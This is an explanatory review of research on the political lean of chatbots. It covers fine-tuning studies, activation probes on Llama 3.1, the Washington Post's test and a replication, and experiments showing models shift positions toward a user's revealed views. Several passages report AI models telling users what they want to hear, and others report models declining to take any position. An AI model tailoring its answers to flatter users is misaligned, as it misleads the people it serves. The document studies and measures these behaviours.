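Training on text with no politics in it can also change a model's score on a political test. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open chat models on eight datasets, one rich in political content and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. They then ran 2,693 tests with the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score.

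Four models, four tasks and two scores make 32 possible shifts for each type of data. Of these, 26 were significant with the neutral data and 24 with the political data, so whether the text was political made no clear difference to how often the scores shifted.

But counting significant shifts ignores their size. When Kamal and colleagues trained Gemma to classify text, the neutral data had a marginal effect on its social score, while the evidence for an effect of the political data was overwhelming. The scores could also have moved in any direction. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may arise because quiz scores tend to move after any further training, but that alone would not explain why the tuned models moved left in every family that Faulborn and colleagues or Aldahoul and colleagues compared.

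Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested something closer to Alexander's theory. If a model learns to answer as a certain type of person, training it to share that person's taste in sport might also change its politics. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a tuned Qwen model on 99 examples in which it named a team from the American South as its favourite, and another copy on 98 examples in which it named a team from a coastal state. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

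Both copies changed in much the same way. On nine questions with answers from 0 to 9, both gave higher scores than the original model to support for gun rights and abortion. Both sometimes scored support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always scored it at 9. When asked to explain a low score, the Southern copy might produce a defense of it, a correction to 9, or a statement that marriage equality is a basic human right.

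This result contradicts what we would expect if a model adopted the whole outlook of whoever its answers resemble, but it is only mild evidence against Alexander's version of that idea. A favourite team is a much weaker clue to someone's politics than thousands of judgements about helpfulness might be. The training also made the models less coherent. One of the coastal copy's explanations of its view on abortion was about anxiety and taco ingredients. Terry also notes that the original model normally denied having opinions, so both copies may mainly have learned to express them.

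### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the five explanations, researchers would need to train many versions of one model and change a single thing each time.

| What changes | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of left- and right-leaning text in pretraining | All post-training | Pretraining text |
| Politics of the raters | Base model, prompts and instructions | Raters' opinions |
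| Instructions about political answers | Base model, prompts and raters | Developers' rules |
| Rewards for accuracy on nonpolitical questions, given or withheld | Base model and prompts | Truthfulness |
| Rewards for kindness on nonpolitical requests, given or withheld | Base model and prompts | The helpful person |

To tell whether the political lean comes from feedback or from pretraining, researchers would have to test the model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, using methods that work on a base model. They would also need to repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance. The reward model should start from the same base model as the language model, because values inherited from a different base model could confuse the result.

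Testing each combination of pretraining text and raters would show how much each cause contributes. For example, if a model pretrained on left-heavy text scored 30 points left of centre with liberal raters and 20 with conservative ones, while a model pretrained on balanced text scored 12 and 2, the text would account for a difference of 18 points and the raters for 10. These numbers are invented, and real effects might not add up so neatly. Raters might, for example, matter more when the base model has no firm position.

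Pretraining several large models just for this would be very expensive. Researchers could instead continue pretraining an existing base model on text with a different balance. This would cost less, but the original text would still have some effect.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did much of the post-training part in *Value Drifts*. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and applied supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They tested versions saved at many points during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The models gave open-ended answers, and GPT-4o judged whether each one supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 judgements and agreed with 92% of them.

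Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. On immigration, the smallest Llama model became more neutral by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Nearly all of this change happened in the first tenth of the training. With Alpaca's machine-written examples, the same model hardly became more neutral, but gave supportive answers 15 points more often. Developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

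Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training then changed much less. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, on two standard sets of comparisons. After training on one of these, UltraFeedback, the percentage-point changes in supportive answers were as follows:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

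Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for abortion but not for climate change, where the rise was 20 or 27 points. The direction also depended on the method. PPO and SimPO mostly turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO made opposing answers 10 points more common on both immigration and climate change. All three methods used the same comparisons, so the judges' opinions alone can't explain the result.

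The researchers thought standard comparisons had little effect because the two answers in a pair usually took similar positions and differed more in style. To test this, they took 9,453 prompts from the two standard sets and had another model write one answer for a position and one against it for each prompt. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left support unchanged, probably because of the KL penalty, but it moved the model further when they reduced the penalty. Preference training can teach a political position if the comparisons contain one and the method allows the model to move.

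Human feedback could still be a cause of the political lean even though supervised fine-tuning has a large effect. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat after its own post-training had taught it to give cautious and neutral replies. A new model that imitates those answers can pick up preferences that raters expressed to another company years earlier.

Bhatia and colleagues started with base models that were already pretrained. Christian and colleagues varied the base model but not the text it was trained on. Neither group compared raters with different political views.

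## How trained models answer political questions

A model asked a political question can argue for one side, set out both sides, decline to take a position, or agree with what the user seems to think. Researchers have found all four responses in current chatbots, sometimes in the same model, and which one they get depends heavily on how they ask.

### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

Tam had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B complete 84 unfinished sentences. Some were about disputed issues ("Abortion access in America should be..."), and others were about history, science or how to cook a steak.

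The base model often completed political sentences as a partisan would, though not always from the same side. It wrote that abortion access should be a right, that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people, and that Donald Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment. When a sentence began with what the Heritage Foundation promotes, the base model continued in the foundation's voice. The tuned model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. It called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments from each side. When the prompt was about steak, the two models gave similar advice.

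Tam also compared what happened inside the models. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Earlier work had recorded the tuned model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The probe gives each of 4,096 activations a weight, and a text's partisan score is the weighted sum

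score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

where h is an activation and w its weight. A positive score means that the text resembles Republican tweets. The base model's scores for the 84 prompts ran from −0.5 to 1.253, a range of 1.753. The tuned model's ran from −0.011 to 0.388, a range of about 0.4. A range depends on the two most extreme prompts, but the standard deviation also fell by more than two-thirds, from 0.235 to 0.07.

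The probe learned only from the tuned model, so Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. The completions are therefore better evidence of what changed. The tuned model's scores can also mislead, since they averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers did not lean right. Tam traced about two-thirds of that figure to a constant that came from the tweets. Most of the part due to the model's activations came from a feature for formal writing with numbered points and cited sources, a style more common in the Republican tweets.

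She then tried to push both versions towards partisan text by altering their activations. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when she strengthened a feature linked to attacks on Joe Biden, and a moral imperative when she strengthened one linked to progressive advocacy. The tuned model gave a neutral description both times. Tam concludes that post-training left the model's internal representation of partisanship in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The disconnection was incomplete, since in the earlier work pushing along the probe's whole direction had made the tuned model reverse its positions.

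This is good evidence that post-training can replace one-sided text with balance, but it comes from one small model that Meta tuned without reinforcement learning. The example answers may also have caused most of the change, as they did on immigration in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

### What forced choice does to the result

Many studies find that models lean left, which needs explaining if tuning makes them balanced. Tam notes that most of these studies use forced-choice tests and argues that the format may create some of the lean. A model that has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more can't reply that there are arguments on both sides, and the answer it picks may happen to be the one the test counts as liberal.

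The effect could be large. Suppose a model answering freely gives balanced answers to 96% of political questions, left-leaning answers to 3% and right-leaning answers to 1%. A forced-choice test rules out balanced answers. If the model keeps the same 3-to-1 split between left and right, the test would record 75% of its answers as left-leaning. These numbers are invented, and Tam did not give Llama a forced-choice test to see whether this happened.

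Other research supports part of her argument. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, the political scientist Timoneda (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Röttger and colleagues that models answer differently in open-ended conversation than on forced-choice questions. Timoneda also describes a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Referendums also force a choice, so the choice of questions must matter as well as the format.

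Real users also force a choice when they ask for a one-word answer or press a chatbot for its opinion, and that choice matters even if the chatbot would otherwise have listed arguments. Most chatbots have guardrails against taking political sides, but Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found the guardrails easy to get around in all but Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

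*PoliticsBench* used role-played scenarios that allowed open answers but put the model under growing pressure to take a side. The pressure made models commit more firmly to a position, raising their commitment from 3.08 on plain political questions to an average of 4.47 during the role play, on a scale from 0 to 5. It did not move them further left, as their political scores changed by only 0.6 points on average between the first and last stages, on a scale from −100 to +100.

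The judges, which were also language models, gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of +15.5. Most of the tested models scored between +19 and +39, so their distance from zero overstates their distance from balance.

The same test included a base and a tuned version of Qwen, which scored 25.7 and 26.1. That looks like evidence that tuning changed nothing, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found a large leftward shift in another Qwen model. But there were only 20 scenarios and scores varied a good deal between them. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

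√(8.2² / 20 + 17.0² / 20) = 4.2 points

A real shift of 8 points in either direction could therefore have gone unnoticed.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test with much less balanced results. The newspaper asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Researchers designed the questions, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

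The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% of its answers and presented both sides in the other 93%.

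The Post had told the models to use no more than 30 words and write at a ninth-grade level, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with two of the models and removed the restrictions in stages. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
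|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, and fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions for which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, where most Republicans would reject the answer the Post counted as right-leaning. A one-sided answer to such a question is weak evidence that a model favours one party.

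The instructions had unexpected effects. The instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to affect the models' answers more than the one about reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The replication's author suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side.

The Post's sample was also small, with 30 labeled answers from each of the six models, so the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

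However, mentioning both sides is a weak test of neutrality. One reader of the replication objected that a model could do so every time and still always prefer the left-wing policy. Under stricter grading, without the Post's instructions and the fringe questions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre overall, though only 10.5% were solidly left. For Claude, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left. The graders were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made the tested models, but the author checked samples of the grading by hand.

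So the 80% figure mostly reflects the conditions of the test, while a milder left lean in GPT-5.5 remains under more natural ones.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Tam's prompts and the Post's questions included no information about the user. Timoneda tested how models respond when a conversation reveals the user's politics, using 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. Each conversation covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism or pineapple on pizza. In most, an invented user gradually revealed an opinion, such as a strongly conservative view of abortion. Every user on a given topic then asked the same question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran each combination of system, topic and opinion 50 times.

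Two language models judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, where it fell on a scale from 0 to 10. For abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. A list of arguments from both sides counted as a refusal unless the system presented a balanced view as its own. The last column shows the lowest and highest average position among user groups, counting only answers that took a position.

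| System | Answers that took no position on abortion | Range of average positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers to most groups |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answers followed the user's opinion, though more closely for strong liberals than for strong conservatives. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but gave strong conservatives a moderate answer on average.

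Gemma, Google's open model, declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers.

Claude gave strong conservatives a direct answer 35% of the time and everyone else 3% of the time. It is unclear whether this favours conservatives, since some of those answers were liberal. When Grok took a position with strong conservatives, it opposed nearly all abortion, but with liberals it stayed near the middle of the scale and did not shift towards their views in the same way.

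On pizza, every system's answers moved towards the user's taste, although Mistral declined to take a position more than half of the time. Timoneda argues that the systems' restraint on abortion is a policy, because the pizza answers show that they can adapt to a user. The word "policy" suggests that the developer chose this restraint, but it could also have emerged from training without anyone choosing it for this topic.

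The systems' answers changed less from user to user where evidence or a moral consensus settles the matter. All six condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave sceptics almost exactly the same answer as everyone else. Gemma declined to answer sceptics about half the time. Grok's score for agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.6 out of 10 when it had no information about the user to 6.8 with strong sceptics.

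Raters' preference for agreement could explain why models agree with users, but it can't by itself explain why this varies by topic. A model that had learned only to agree would have agreed about abortion and Nazism too, so something else in the training or the product must have kept the models from agreeing on those topics.

An average score hides most of these patterns. If a researcher counts refusals as 5, the middle of the scale, Gemma and Claude both look centrist because Gemma never answers and Claude rarely does. Timoneda also ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. When it answered, Grok 3 moved strongly towards both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3, tested in July, moved strongly only towards conservatives. With refusals counted as 5, their averages hardly differed, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

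Timoneda's conversations also complicate the Post's ranking. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers to the Post but took conservative positions on abortion with Timoneda's users. Both results can be right, because the Post's questions covered other subjects and didn't indicate who was asking.

Two of the systems under test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers. They agreed closely with each other, and the main results held with either one alone. A person who classified 700 of the answers gave broadly similar scores, with a correlation of 0.74. The estimates of how far the models followed the user on abortion are based on 65 answers for Claude and 122 for Grok, so the refusal rates are more reliable for both.

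Users also sometimes ask for an answer that depends on their politics, as when they want to know which party shares their views. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models for voting advice on behalf of 36,300 invented voters during Japan's 2026 general election. The voters' policy positions changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, and their demographic details by at most 7. But all five models recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, so an answer that fits the user can still favour one party over its rivals.

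### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. The press report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* describes the test as about 500 questions based on US party platforms and culturally important issues. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged conservative wording to neutral to emotionally charged liberal wording. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than earlier models, and that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias.

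OpenAI's figure of 0.01% looks small because it is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. If only 0.1% were political, it would be 10%. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how the models respond when somebody asks about politics. It also covers earlier models than the Post's result does and is based on a different definition of bias, so the two results don't contradict each other.

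NEPC's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?* objects that slanting a question changes it, so a fair answer to a hostile version may have to differ from a fair answer to a neutral one. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, replied that several studies since GPT-5's release still found a left-wing bias.

Anthropic's November 2025 test compares the help that models give to paired left-leaning and right-leaning requests on the same subject. AI models grade the answers. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Two rivals scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test to favor them.

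Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 28% of its answers. This is compatible with a score of 94% for even-handedness, because a model that writes an equally good one-sided essay for each party treats them evenly. By the Post's standard, half of those essays would show left-leaning bias. *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Anthropic conceded there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

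Both companies' tests varied the slant of the request but left out anything the model had learned about the user earlier in a conversation. A model could do well on either test and still answer one group of users more often than another, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on abortion.

### What would count as neutral

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) offers a standard that doesn't rely on a grader's idea of balance. Stray first rejects the rule that a chatbot should never change anyone's political opinions. A developer could train a model to follow this rule by rewarding answers that left people's views unchanged. But people sometimes ought to change their minds, and a model trained this way would learn to hide good arguments, or even lie, to keep them from doing so.

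He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest approval that both sides can reach equally. Take three possible answers to a question about gun control, with invented approval rates:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
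|---|---|---|
| Argues mainly for gun control | 90% | 35% |
| Explains the best case for each side | 72% | 72% |
| Says only that people disagree | 40% | 40% |

The second answer wins. The third treats the sides equally too, but few people on either side feel that it represents them.

This standard would penalise both slant and empty caution. Like RLHF, it relies on approval, but the larger side can't outvote the smaller one. However, someone must survey people about each answer and decide who counts as a side, which can vary by country. Publicly funded healthcare, for example, divides American parties much more than it divides those in many other rich countries. An answer can also represent each view fairly and still get facts wrong. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal answer and presents it as a default when there is no more specific knowledge.

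Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tried to train a model to treat comparable requests alike. They were concerned with bias that shows only when answers are compared, because each answer might seem reasonable alone. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it gave a long critique. When they asked it to attack Islam in the same way, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and instead criticized particular laws and movements.

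They built a test from pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and scored models' answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is higher when a model uses the same tone and framing for both subjects. What they call helpfulness consistency is higher when its answers are direct and substantial. A model that hedges on everything scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically adopts the slant of each request does the reverse.

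To train for both, they used reinforcement learning with an AI judge on Qwen3-14B, an open model, with roughly 500 prompts for each goal. On the prompts about framing, the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

This follows the design of OpenAI's safety training. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on sentiment consistency and 76.3% on helpfulness consistency, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and 72.8%.

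About a thousand prompts were enough to considerably change how a model answered political questions. This is further evidence that post-training can produce balance if developers reward it, though no human rated the answers. The comparison with commercial models is less impressive because nobody had trained those models for this test. During training, the judge defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written both answers in advance, so a lopsided pair would move the midpoint.

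Another weakness of the helpfulness score is that it doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally, because it is an average over all answers. A model that scored 100% on left-wing requests and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, the same as a model that scored 75% on both.

The same answer can count as a success or a failure depending on which of these definitions we use. For example, a model asked about abortion might give a fair list of arguments on each side and no verdict.

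| Source | How it would treat the answer |
|---|---|
| Tam | Neutral |
| The Washington Post's test | Balanced, because it contains both sides |
| Timoneda | A refusal |
| Phan and colleagues | Probably consistent in tone, but not very helpful |
| Stray | Neutral if equally many people on each side feel fairly represented, and no other answer does better |

Much of the disagreement over whether chatbots are balanced or evasive comes from people classifying the same kind of response differently. A summary of the debate helps a user who wanted to understand it, but does not answer one who asked what the model thinks.

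### Why finished products can't isolate RLHF

Timoneda distinguishes a trained model from the assistant a company builds around it. The company can add a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. It can also use a classifier to block some requests before they reach the model, and a filter to change answers afterwards. Companies disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given answer.

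Suppose a chatbot takes a position on abortion in 30% of conversations. Training may have taught the model to do so 30% of the time. Or the model may take a position 60% of the time, with a filter that blocks half of those answers. A system prompt that asks for caution could also reduce a higher rate to 30%. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

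System prompts can have large effects on political answers. In the replication, GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers less than half as often without the Post's instructions, which contained nothing about politics. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan) quotes a system prompt from xAI that lets Grok ignore a user's restrictions when a subjective political question forces "a certain format or partisan response". A forced-choice test of a Grok product with that prompt would partly measure how well the model follows the prompt.

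Grok also gave only right-leaning arguments about trans rights in the Post's test, which matches Elon Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone deliberately intervened. Even if that is right, the intervention could have been a line in a system prompt, a set of example answers or a change to the rewards.

Timoneda ran Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek on local machines, without the products built around them, so a filter on Google's servers can't explain why Gemma never took a position on abortion. The reason is presumably in the model itself. But Google may have trained it to decline using example answers, human comparisons or AI feedback, and the test can't show which.

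Tam's comparison also includes the base model, but it still treats post-training as a single change. Outside researchers can test the stages of post-training separately only on open models whose developers release the intermediate versions. Only the companies themselves can run such tests on the chatbots that most people use.
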